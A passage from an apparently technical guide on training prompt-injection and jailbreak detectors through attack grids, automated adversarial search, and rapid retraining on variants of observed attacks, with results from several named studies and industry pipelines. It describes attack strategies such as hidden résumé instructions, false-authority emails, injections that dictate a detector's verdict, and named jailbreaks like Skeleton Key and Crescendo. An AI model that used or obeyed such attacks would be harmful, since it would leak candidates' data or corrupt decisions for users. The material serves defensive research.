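A smaller team can organise its guesses about future attacks in a grid. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described this method at the 2026 security conference Realigned, according to SecWest's summary of his talk. His team had no collection of attacks, so they listed attackers' goals and the framings that disguise them, then generated harmful prompts that combined the two. An automated judge checked the labels. The resulting classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and which framing it uses.

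Part of a grid for the hiring assistant might look like this:

| Goal | False authority | Fake test | False claim that the task is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a better score | A note claims that the recruiter has already approved the applicant | A résumé poses as a test file that should get full marks | A passage imitates the end of the scoring and supplies a result |
| Obtain other candidates' files | An email claims that the legal department needs them | An email presents sending them as a check of the mail system | A note claims that hiring has finished and the files must go to an outside archive |

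Ten goals and twelve framings give 120 cells, and allowing pairs of framings adds another 660. A developer can quickly see which cells have few examples, which is harder with an unsorted collection of attacks.

The developer can also use the grid to test the detector on attacks left out of training. If the developer leaves out random cells, the detector will still have been trained on each goal and each framing in other cells, so the test measures only how well it handles new combinations. Leaving out every example of one framing makes the test harder and closer to a test of a new strategy.

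After release, Bolloju's team kept testing the classifier with programs that look for attacks it misses. They retrained it on those attacks and on legitimate prompts it had blocked. A new version replaced the old one only if its detection rate held up and its false alarms stayed within a set limit. The testing found attacks the classifier had confidently passed as harmless, which the team couldn't see in their earlier measurements. SecWest's summary gives no detection or false alarm rates, so the talk is better evidence that a team can build a classifier this way than that the classifier works well.

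A grid can contain only the goals and framings that someone thought of. For example, a grid of disguised commands would not include the hidden skill lists in the hireEZ résumés.

### Harms that depend on context

Written rules work best when the forbidden content is dangerous no matter who asks for it. Harmful and legitimate requests can be hard to separate even in weapons-related fields. Anthropic notes that researchers studying a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. It also keeps a "safety margin" that blocks many requests it would prefer to allow.

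Rules also leave out harms that their writers did not consider. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for possible harm right after responding. Since June 2026, these assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Prompt injections are harder for an output classifier to detect than jailbreaks. When a hidden instruction raises an applicant's score, the assistant's output looks like any legitimate ranking. Output classifiers are still suitable for some injections, such as attempts to extract the confidential scoring rules, because a successful answer must contain those rules, whatever trick the user tried.

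A developer can write rules that treat an action as harmful only in certain circumstances. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) pairs written rules with records of what a web agent did. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without an earlier confirmation step, so the same click can be allowed in one record and a violation in another. The researchers built more than 314,000 pairs from 733 records and 2,195 rules, and trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier on a benchmark drawn from this material.

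Labels for actions can be more reliable than labels for text, because a developer can run the action and see what happens. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) runs actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, including actions that the current detector would have blocked. A language model then labels each action using the rules and the observed outcome. The detector learns from these labels but gets only the information available before an action runs, as in real use.

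The hiring assistant could have a rule against sending a candidate's file to an address that the recruiter has not approved. The developer would generate pairs of nearly identical emails, one to an approved address and one to an unapproved one. A detector trained on them could stop data theft however the attacker phrased the injection, much as the output classifier can catch a weapons recipe even when the jailbreak is unfamiliar. For a rule this precise, an ordinary program that checks the address would be more dependable. A trained detector is more useful when the rule requires judgement, such as deciding whether an email discloses more about a candidate than the recruiter's request required.

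Neither kind of rule solves the problem of inflated scores, because the assistant is supposed to give some applicants high scores. The developer would need a rule about the résumé itself, such as one forbidding instructions to the screening system. From that rule, a model could generate many résumés that break it and many honest ones that look similar, but catching hidden skill lists would take a second rule forbidding text that a human reader cannot see.

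## Generating training attacks by automated search

Instead of listing goals and framings by hand, a developer can leave part of the guessing to a program that tries out attacks and keeps the ones that work. The search runs in a loop:

1. A language model writes a batch of attacks, either by varying known ones or from a description of the attacker's goal.
2. Software tries each attack on the defended application and checks whether it succeeded.
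3. The developer adds the successful attacks to the training data, together with benign examples, and retrains the defence.
4. The search starts again against the retrained defence.

If the developer is training the application's own model, an attack succeeds when the model obeys it. If the developer is training a detector, the attack must also get past the detector. Text that gets past the detector but has no effect on the model is harmless, and training on it would teach the detector to flag harmless text.

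### Training a detector on the attacks it misses

Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, describe a loop of this kind that the security company Palo Alto Networks built for a detector. They collected about 4,500 known attacks and set 1,000 aside for testing. Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads five example attacks and writes a new one.
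2. GPT-4o, now acting as the target, answers the new attack, and a judge model scores the result for harm from 1 to 10.
3. In some versions, software rewrites the attack by paraphrasing it, changing its capitals and punctuation, or wrapping it in another format. It rewrites benign prompts in the same way, so that the detector does not learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of an attack.
4. The detector, an open-source classifier from the company Protect AI, labels the prompts. The attacks it misses, known as hard negatives, can serve as examples for the next round.

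The judge matters because 65% of the first batch scored 1, meaning the target refused or gave a harmless answer. Chen and colleagues give the cut-off for keeping an attack as 2 in one place and 1 in another. A cut-off of 1 would keep every attack, so many of those used for training may have failed.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing the five examples. The baseline used only the original attacks, and the most aggressive version used only attacks that the detector had missed. They ran ten rounds without retraining the detector, to see how evasive the attacks became. They then retrained it on the resulting attacks and tested it on the held-out set, where it had scored 82.1% before retraining.

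| Examples given to the generator | Paraphrasing | Generated prompts labelled correctly, round 1 | Round 10 | Held-out prompts labelled correctly after 5 rounds of data | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | No | 95.7% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| Original attacks | Yes | 67.4% | 66.2% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Three original, two missed | No | 81.6% | 83.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
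| Missed attacks | No | 58.6% | 55.2% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Missed attacks | Yes | 37.0% | 31.8% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

Before the search began, the detector labelled 95.9% of the generated prompts correctly. Paraphrasing and building on missed attacks each made the new attacks much harder to detect, and together they reduced the detector's accuracy to 31.8%. Most of the drop came in the first round, and the next nine rounds lowered accuracy by only about five more points. A developer could therefore find many of a detector's weak spots in very few rounds, although the early plateau may also mean that the generator kept reusing the same few weak spots.

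### What the retraining improved

The 32% in the table is for generated prompts and the 94% is for the held-out set, so the difference between them is not the gain from retraining. The measured gain is about 12 points. Chen and colleagues do not report how the retrained detector performed on the generated attacks it had missed before retraining.

Most of the 12 points came from fewer false alarms. Before retraining, the detector caught 93% to 98% of each type of attack in the held-out set, but it wrongly flagged 29.6% of the benign prompts. After five rounds of data, the version trained on a mix of original and missed attacks wrongly flagged 9.7%, and its detection rates rose by 0.4 to 6.2 points. (The published breakdown has identical rows for some versions whose overall scores differ, so part of it is probably wrong.) A 9.7% false alarm rate is still far too high for the hiring assistant,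 because the detector would flag about 960 of 9,900 honest résumés.

On a version of the held-out set with reworded and reformatted prompts, false alarms fell even further, from 72.4% to 9.7%. But the detector now caught fewer attacks of every type, and its detection rate on role-play attacks fell by about ten points. So part of the improvement in accuracy came from the detector becoming more likely to label any prompt benign.

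The harder attacks also brought no clear advantage. Detectors trained on plain paraphrases of the original attacks ended at 94.1%, and those trained on paraphrased versions of missed attacks ended at 94.2%, although the paraphrases of missed attacks had been far better at fooling the original detector. Chance alone could produce differences of about a point in a test set of this size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harder attacks made the detectors more durably robust, but that the test was too easy to show it. That may be true, but confirming it would require a harder test. Building on missed attacks did save time compared with the plainest baseline, which needed ten rounds to reach a level that the other versions reached in five.

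Reducing a detector's false alarms on one collection of benign text may not reduce them on another. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), researchers retrained two detectors with up to 419 harmless prompts full of security vocabulary. The benefit did not carry over to similar harmless prompts from outside sources, no matter how many examples they added. A developer who wants the hiring assistant's detector to stop flagging security engineers' résumés would therefore do better to collect real ones than to write imitations.

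### Attackers and detectors that train together

HASTE retrains the detector only after five or ten rounds. In other systems, the attacker and the defence take turns throughout. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector this way for web-browsing agents. The detector runs alongside the agent and reads both the page's code and a screenshot.

Most of the training data came from ordinary generation. The researchers inserted text into real web pages and into replicas of email, messaging and shopping sites, producing about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them attacks. For each attack, they had a model write a benign text for the same position on the same page, so the detector could not simply flag every pop-up or banner.

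In the last step, the search, an attacking model had up to five tries to get an injection past the current detector on a given page. It kept a record of what had failed and what had worked on that site. A second model discarded texts that did not serve the attacker's goal or would look out of place. The successful attacks became training data for the next version of the detector. That version earned a full reward for giving both the correct label and the correct location of the injection, and half for the correct label alone.

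The attacker's success rate fell with each cycle. In the final cycle, on sites absent from training, it was close to zero with five tries per page and between 3% and 6% with ten. This is direct evidence that a loop can strengthen a detector, but the test used the same attacker that the detector had trained against. A better check used an outside attack program on text tasks such as summarising and answering questions. The program succeeded in about 3% of cases against this detector, 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against PromptGuard.

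On harmless web tasks, the new detector wrongly flagged only about 0.25% of the agent's steps. This figure doesn't cover the text tasks. A low attack success rate there would mean much less if the detector also flagged many harmless documents, as DataSentinel did with the hireEZ résumés.

One result from the same study suggests that training on a strategy someone has thought of can work without an automated search. An early version of the detector did badly against injections that addressed the detector and tried to dictate its verdict. On one benchmark, the larger version caught only 17% of them when they appeared in both the page's code and the screenshot. Cao and colleagues then added 10,500 examples of this strategy and as many benign examples to the training data. After that, the detector caught every such attack in their tests, including ones with new wording.

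The argument for updating the attacker during training is that a defence soon learns all it can from a fixed set of attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) trains an attacker and a defence for LLM agents together. When the attacks were fixed, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and then levelled off. When the attacker kept learning, its success rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When only the attacker learned, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The faster fall with fixed attacks is a poor measure of security because the defence had already seen those attacks.

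A defence may become worse at stopping old attacks as it learns to stop new ones. *CoER* (2026) therefore trains an agent against past versions of the attacker as well as the current one.

### Do more successful attacks make better training data?

In their work on PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested the natural assumption that the best search program is the one that breaks the most tasks, since it supplies the most training examples. They hardened the agent's own model rather than training a separate detector, so their results measure how often an agent carried out an injected task.

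They compared two published search programs, RL-Hammer (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026, *PISmith*). Both use reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks, receives a reward when the target obeys, and gradually produces more text like the attacks that worked. RL-Hammer reached a 98% success rate against GPT-4o. PISmith, trained on 100 examples from one set of questions, averaged an 87% success rate on the first attempt across 13 datasets, against a small model that SecAlign had hardened.

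The comparison had three stages:

1. Each program attacked an undefended agent on 560 training tasks. Each task paired a legitimate request with an injected one. The researchers kept every attack that worked.
2. They trained copies of the agent on each collection, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. In supervised training, it learned to copy the actions it would have taken if the injection had been absent.
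3. They tested each trained agent on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks that had played no part in training. One was a fixed attack. The other two were searches that could revise an injection about 250 times. The worst-case success rate is the highest of the three.

On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were much closer, at 27.32% and 25.18%, with 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Yet the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings:

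| Agent and training method | Worst-case attack success after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

With 40 test tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three gaps are only one or two tasks. Even the largest gap could arise by chance about one time in ten, if the two results are treated as independent samples. This is only weak evidence that PISmith's larger collection made the agent less secure. The evidence is clearer that thousands of extra successful attacks brought no visible benefit.

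The training method mattered at least as much as the collection. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case rate of 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after supervised training. But supervised training also reduced success on ordinary tasks, from 61.9% to 53.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 40.2% to 16.5% for Llama. An agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind will probably carry out fewer injected ones too.

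### Many attacks, few strategies

He and colleagues think that the search programs kept finding the same few strategies. A small example shows how reinforcement learning encourages this. The programs write several attacks on a task and score each one relative to the group:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a program writes six attacks. Three reuse a strategy that has worked before, and each succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The other three try something new and earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so normalizing the rewards gives the familiar attacks +1 and the new ones −1. The program becomes more likely to reuse the familiar strategy and less likely to try new ones, although a new strategy might have worked after a few more tries.

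Yin and colleagues describe the same problem from the attacker's side. When a defence blocks nearly everything, the program overfits to its rare successes, its attacks become more alike, and it stops exploring. PISmith counters this with a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once attacks start to succeed. That is sensible for testing whether a defence can be broken, but collecting training data requires the search to continue.

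Rewarding different wording does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tried several rewards for variety in RL-Hammer, but the program often earned them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. In one run it ended up using the same opening and closing sentences for every goal, so a simple template could have replaced the program.

To check for repetition, He and colleagues built a dictionary of strategies every 25 training steps from all the successful attacks so far. They then used their explainability score to measure how well the dictionary explained a separate family of attacks. If a program kept discovering strategies that other attackers also use, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.35 out of 1 on Llama and was lower on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. The test used only one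 outside family of attacks, so it shows that the programs lacked coverage of that family and suggests that they lacked coverage of others too.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a different search method. The researchers ran up to 100 independent search agents against GPT-4o-mini, an older model. About 20 agents were enough to find four types of attack. Adding more agents raised the number of attacks from 10 to 54 but revealed no new types. With a simple keyword filter in front of the model, the search found more attacks at some agent counts, all of a single type that the filter let through. A search against a guarded application may therefore find the guard's most obvious gap repeatedly without exploring the others.

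Bhatt and colleagues also found that the number of suspected attacks ranged from 0 to 16 when they changed only the random starting point. This makes comparisons between search programs less reliable, and chance could account for part of the difference between RL-Hammer and PISmith. Between 70% and 90% of the suspected attacks were false, so the results also depend heavily on how success is checked.

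### Rewarding strategies that are new

PIPETTE's own search program gets the ordinary reward for success and an additional one for coverage:

*r* = success × (1 − explainability).

Success is 1 if the agent carried out the injected task and 0 if it did not. Explainability is the attack's score against the current dictionary, from 0 to 1. Three invented cases show the effect:

| Attack | Success | Explainability | Coverage reward |
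|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar strategy in new words | 1 | 0.9 | 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 |
| An unfamiliar strategy that works | 1 | 0.2 | 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| An unfamiliar text that does nothing | 0 | 0.1 | 0 × (1 − 0.1) = 0 |

Multiplying by success prevents the program from earning a reward for nonsense, which no dictionary would explain. Every 25 steps, the researchers rebuild the dictionary and add strategies from successful attacks that scored below 0.5. After the unfamiliar strategy in the second row is added, its explainability might rise to 0.9, and repeating it would then earn only 0.1. The dictionary keeps its old entries so that the program can't return to an earlier strategy and collect the reward again.

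The program scores success and coverage separately within each group of attacks, then adds the two scores. If all the attacks in a group succeed, they get the same success reward, but the least familiar ones still get a higher coverage reward.

With the same two methods as before, agents trained on this program's attacks did better in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. On Llama, the corresponding rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. PIPETTE's dictionaries also explained more of the outside attacks, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77.

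PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so size may have contributed. But size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On Llama, PIPETTE had only about 18% more attacks than PISmith, yet the worst-case rate after reinforcement learning fell from 27.5% to 10.0%. He and colleagues acknowledge that the programs also differed in other ways, and that they have not shown low coverage to be the only cause.

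### How the hardened agents fared

The complete system also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data it has just read contains any instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. Training also rewards individual words in the agent's output if they are more likely when the researchers tell the agent to ignore the injection than when they tell it to obey.

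They then attacked the hardened agents with the two searches that adapt, again on the 40 tasks:

| Model | Tree search, before PIPETTE | After | Evolutionary search, before PIPETTE | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The remaining success rates of 0–10% correspond to zero to four tasks. The agents kept most of their usefulness. After hardening, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8%, down from 93.8%. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task in 87.5–90% of cases, down from 97.5% before hardening.

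Several things limit what these results can support:

- The models have between 4 and 27 billion parameters and are much weaker than today's best.
- The researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots and are not estimates for agents in general.
- The training and test benchmarks share tools for email, files and banking, and some injected tasks have similar goals, such as sending money to the attacker.
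- A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks, and another guided the search by scoring failed attempts. A stronger attacker or more attempts could succeed more often.
- The explainability scores depend on a language model's unchecked judgement. (Software checked directly whether the agent had carried out the injected task, so the attack success rates do not depend on a grader's opinion.)
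- The search ran once, against the original agent. Weaknesses that appeared only after hardening would have gone unnoticed.

### What carries over to detectors

Chen et al. and Cao et al. trained detectors, so their work directly supports searching for a detector's misses and retraining on them. The evidence that coverage of strategies matters more than the number of attacks comes from agents, so applying it to detectors is an inference. It fits with classifiers being reliable mainly on inputs similar to their training examples. Suppose attackers use ten strategies equally often, and a detector catches 95% of attacks that use a strategy from its training data and 30% of the rest. A detector trained on 7,000 attacks that cover two of the strategies would catch 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43% of attacks. One trained on 4,000 attacks that cover six would catch 69%.

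A little direct evidence suggests that varied training data helps a detector. In *GuardNet* (2026), adding new sources of training data improved a small detector more than a technical change meant to reduce overfitting did, and removing some sources made it clearly worse. However, one of the paper's main tests had only 50 examples, all written by a language model.

Coverage could matter even more for a detector than for an agent. An agent has its user's request, so it can learn a general habit of not following instructions found in documents and apply it to strategies that were not in its training data. A detector that reads only the document lacks that context and must rely more on training on similar attacks. Small classifiers are also more easily fooled by changes of wording, as the effect of paraphrasing in HASTE shows, so the reworded attacks that were of little use to He and colleagues'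 agents might still be worth including in a detector's training data.

PIPETTE's attack success rates do not apply to detectors. Its success in keeping agents useful does not either, because a hardened agent can ignore an injection and still use the rest of the document. In the same experiments, the detectors PromptGuard and PIGuard discarded everything the agent had just retrieved whenever they flagged it. Under fixed attacks, Qwen3-4B finished 25.5% of users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 57.9% for the agent that PIPETTE had hardened.

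A developer could adapt the coverage reward to a detector by rewarding only attacks that the detector misses, that work on the model, and that the dictionary cannot explain. It is easy to check whether an attack worked when the attacker wants the hiring assistant to send a file to an outside address, since software can detect whether the email was sent.

An attack's success is much harder to check when the attacker is a job applicant who wants a better score. If the search counted any text that raised the score as a success, it would soon generate descriptions of relevant experience, which work very well, and the detector would learn to flag good applicants. The developer could instead count only score-raising text that a human reader cannot see on the page. The search might well then find hidden skill lists, even if nobody had thought to write a rule about them.

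## Turning a first sighting into protection against its variants

Written rules and automated search both try to produce attacks before anyone uses them. A less ambitious approach is to wait until someone has used an attack once, then predict its variants. Suppose a recruiter finds a résumé with a hidden note disguised as an order from the head of personnel. The developer can have a language model write a thousand similar notes, for other jobs and with other demands, and retrain the hiring assistant's detector on them. The developer already knows the strategy and only has to guess how other applicants will change it. But this approach doesn't stop the first attack, and it works only if somebody notices that attack.

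### The Rapid Response experiment

The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed measuring how well a defence recovers after it has seen a few successful attacks. Their benchmark has six jailbreak strategies, each with an altered version that stands in for an attacker's next move:

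| Strategy | What the attack does | What the altered version changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An LLM rewrites a request until it works | Adds translation, misspellings and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task, such as completing code | Uses a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Adds a second competing instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
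| Crescendo | Approaches the forbidden topic over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

To predict variants, a language model read one observed jailbreak, summarised its strategy, and applied the strategy to a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts per strategy and called the process "proliferation". They then compared five ways of using the results to protect GPT-4o and two small open-weight models:

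- **Fine-tuning** retrains the detector, Llama Guard 2, on the observed attacks, their variants and an equal number of benign prompts.
- **Text patterns** are regular expressions, which match particular strings of characters. An LLM writes them, and the system blocks any input that matches one.
- **An embedding classifier** learns to separate attacks from benign prompts using their embeddings.
- **Examples in the prompt** give the detector the five known attacks most similar to each new input.
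- **A defensive suffix** adds a reminder to the user's prompt. It acts on the guarded model, so it isn't a detector.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. It also raised refusals of ordinary prompts less than the other methods did. The refusal test somewhat favored fine-tuning, though, because the benign training prompts and the test prompts came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, which the original detector had probably never seen.

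Both test sets contain attacks similar to those the detector learned from. The first changes the wording and the harmful request, and the second mostly adds a new disguise to a known strategy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one example of an attack can protect against its close variants, but it does not measure protection against a seventh strategy.

### Why fine-tuning did better than text patterns

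After one example of each attack strategy, the text patterns cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 15. They lost much more of their effect than fine-tuning did when the attacks changed, probably because a pattern matches characters. The LLM wrote each pattern to match one known attack and no known benign prompt, which favours distinctive phrases. A misspelling, a translation or a new code removes those phrases.

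A fine-tuned detector scores the whole text, and Llama Guard 2 had already learned a good deal about language and harmful requests. Its 1,000 variants used the same strategy for different requests, so the strategy was the most reliable clue they shared. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but another of their experiments fits it. The fine-tuned detector let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both test sets, when trained on copies of the observed attack alone, and about 1.3% when trained on the full set of variants. The same variants only halved the attack success rate against text patterns.

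The number of variants mattered more than the model that wrote them. Moving from the weakest generator to the strongest reduced attack success against the fine-tuned detector by about 40%, though a stronger generator did not always do better. Some variants also failed to preserve the original request. One that was supposed to ask for a bomb instead asked for a household device to warn the neighbours of an emergency. A developer should therefore check the variants before training on them.

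### From the benchmark to working products

Anthropic has since adopted the method for its Constitutional Classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from human red-teamers, split in two by date. Training the classifiers on variants of the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting attacks by date is a better test than altering known ones, because people wrote the later attacks and the researchers didn't choose how they would differ. But both halves came from one red-teaming programme, so participants may have written many of the later attacks by refining their earlier ones. The gain also came with more false alarms, which rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of hard biology questions. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce them.

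The security company Sangfor has automated most of the process for a detector in commercial use, as Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. For a new jailbreak technique, one round goes like this:

1. Staff confirm the technique, describe it, and supply at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Language models work out how the technique rewrites a request, then rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in the same way. This takes about five hours and gives about 4,000 examples.
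3. A second program checks the labels. It keeps every example that the current detector gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
4. The system retrains the detector on the data from all rounds so far, which takes about six hours. It releases the result only if the new detector handles the new threat well and has not become much worse on any old one.

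Rewriting harmless requests in step 2 corrects a weakness of simple proliferation, which produces only attacks in the new style. Before the update, Sangfor's detector flagged 97.4% of harmful prompts that used role-play, one of the new threats, and 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterwards it flagged 97.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.7% of the harmless ones. The first sighting of a new style can therefore be either a missed attack or a run of false alarms.

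A round took 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours with the company's earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples write such languages badly. The update also improved the detector's results on attacks that the researchers had reproduced from three published papers and kept out of training. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 71–82 to 92–97. Those attacks used the same three techniques as the training data, so this is again evidence about variants.

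Needing 30 examples is a step back from the single example needed in *Rapid Response*. Sangfor may receive a common jailbreak from its customers dozens of times, but a thief who targets one employer's candidate files might attack only once.

A more public case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Anthropic gives no figure for how well it blocks altered versions of the technique.

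### Cisco's platform

An application's developer does not have to be the first victim. Cisco, which sells detectors to other companies, tries to learn of attacks from other people's reports and protect its customers before the attacks reach them. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe its system in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*:

1. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports. Analysts add anything else they find.
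2. A language model compares each report with a list of priorities and gives it a score. High-scoring reports go to an analyst, and the rest go to an archive.
3. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, the analyst writes a text rule in YARA, a tool that malware researchers developed. Cisco runs the rule on its stored prompts to see what it would newly block, then releases it gradually.
4. Analysts add the attack technique to a generator, which applies it to a stock of harmful requests and so produces training data for the detector.
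5. The retrained detector runs in "shadow mode" beside the current one. It scores inputs without blocking anything, so that staff can compare the two.
6. Customers move to the new version in stages. The old version stays in place, and Cisco can switch back at once if something goes wrong.

The text rules exist because a new detector takes days to weeks to release. Retraining can also change how a detector classifies inputs unrelated to the new attack, while the effect of a text rule is easy to predict. The weakness of text patterns in *Rapid Response* matters less here, because the rule only has to work until the retrained detector is ready. An attacker who rewords the attack in the meantime may still get past the rule.

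The score that decides which reports an analyst sees is

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3.

- *T* is the average priority of the attack techniques in the report, which reflects how likely and how harmful they are.
- *M* is the average priority of the affected models or applications.
- *S* is the credibility of the source.
- *E* is how easy the attack is to carry out, together with how easily Cisco could write a rule or get training data for it.

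The weights add up to 3, so *P* is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 5. A report with *T* = 4, *M* = 4, *S* = 3 and *E* = 4 scores (4 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 3.67.

The formula can underrate reports of novel attacks, because a technique that isn't on the priority list gets the lowest possible score. If that is 0, the same report scores (0 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 2.33 when its technique is new, and it may go to the archive. Many new techniques first appear in preprints, which also get a low credibility score because nobody has reviewed them and some of the attacks are only theoretical. Analysts can correct the scores by hand if they check them.

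Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks handles exceptions differently. It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, and staff can rate the jailbreak higher but not lower. Cisco could use a similar override to send every unlisted technique to an analyst, although it ranks unconfirmed reports, while Anthropic rates jailbreaks already shown to work.

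Swanda and colleagues write that use by business customers has validated the platform, but they publish no detection rates, false alarm rates or response times for particular attacks. The design is plausible. A controlled test of it would have to compare customers who got the rapid updates with similar customers who did not.

### What delay costs

The delay between the first successful attack and protection is the time it takes to notice the attack, build a defence and release it. Building the defence is now the quickest step. Anthropic needs 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but releasing it can take days. The company says it can often complete an adjustment in 1 to 10 days, but that attacks which expose a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address.

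A simple model shows why noticing matters so much. Suppose attackers use a new strategy at a steady rate for *H* days, protection arrives after *W* days, and it then makes attacks *k* times less successful. The share of the harm that remains is

(*W* + (*H* − *W*)/*k*) / *H*.

Over 100 days, with the two reductions from *Rapid Response*, this gives:

| Days until protection | Harm remaining if attacks become 15 times less successful | Harm remaining if they become 240 times less successful |
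|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| 30 | 34.7% | 30.3% |

After a month's delay, even a far better detector makes little difference. But real attacks rarely arrive at a steady rate. If most attacks come after the technique is published, as with the software flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied, a late response prevents more harm than the table suggests. It prevents less if a small group keeps the technique to itself and uses it heavily at first.

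### Who notices the first success?

*Rapid Response* assumes that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's output. This is reasonable for a request for weapons instructions, because the answer contains them. It is much less safe for prompt injection, because many of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected left no sign in the agent's final answer. For example, if a recruiter's assistant emailed files to a stranger and didn't mention it, the recruiter wouldn't know to report it. The developer would have to find the attack in the record of the assistant's actions.

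A detector trained on its own verdicts can keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks, but it tends to miss the abruptly different attacks that matter most. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained a detector every week on new prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 4% to 0.3%, with no new human labels after the first month. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. When an attack is abruptly different, the detector labels it "benign", and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

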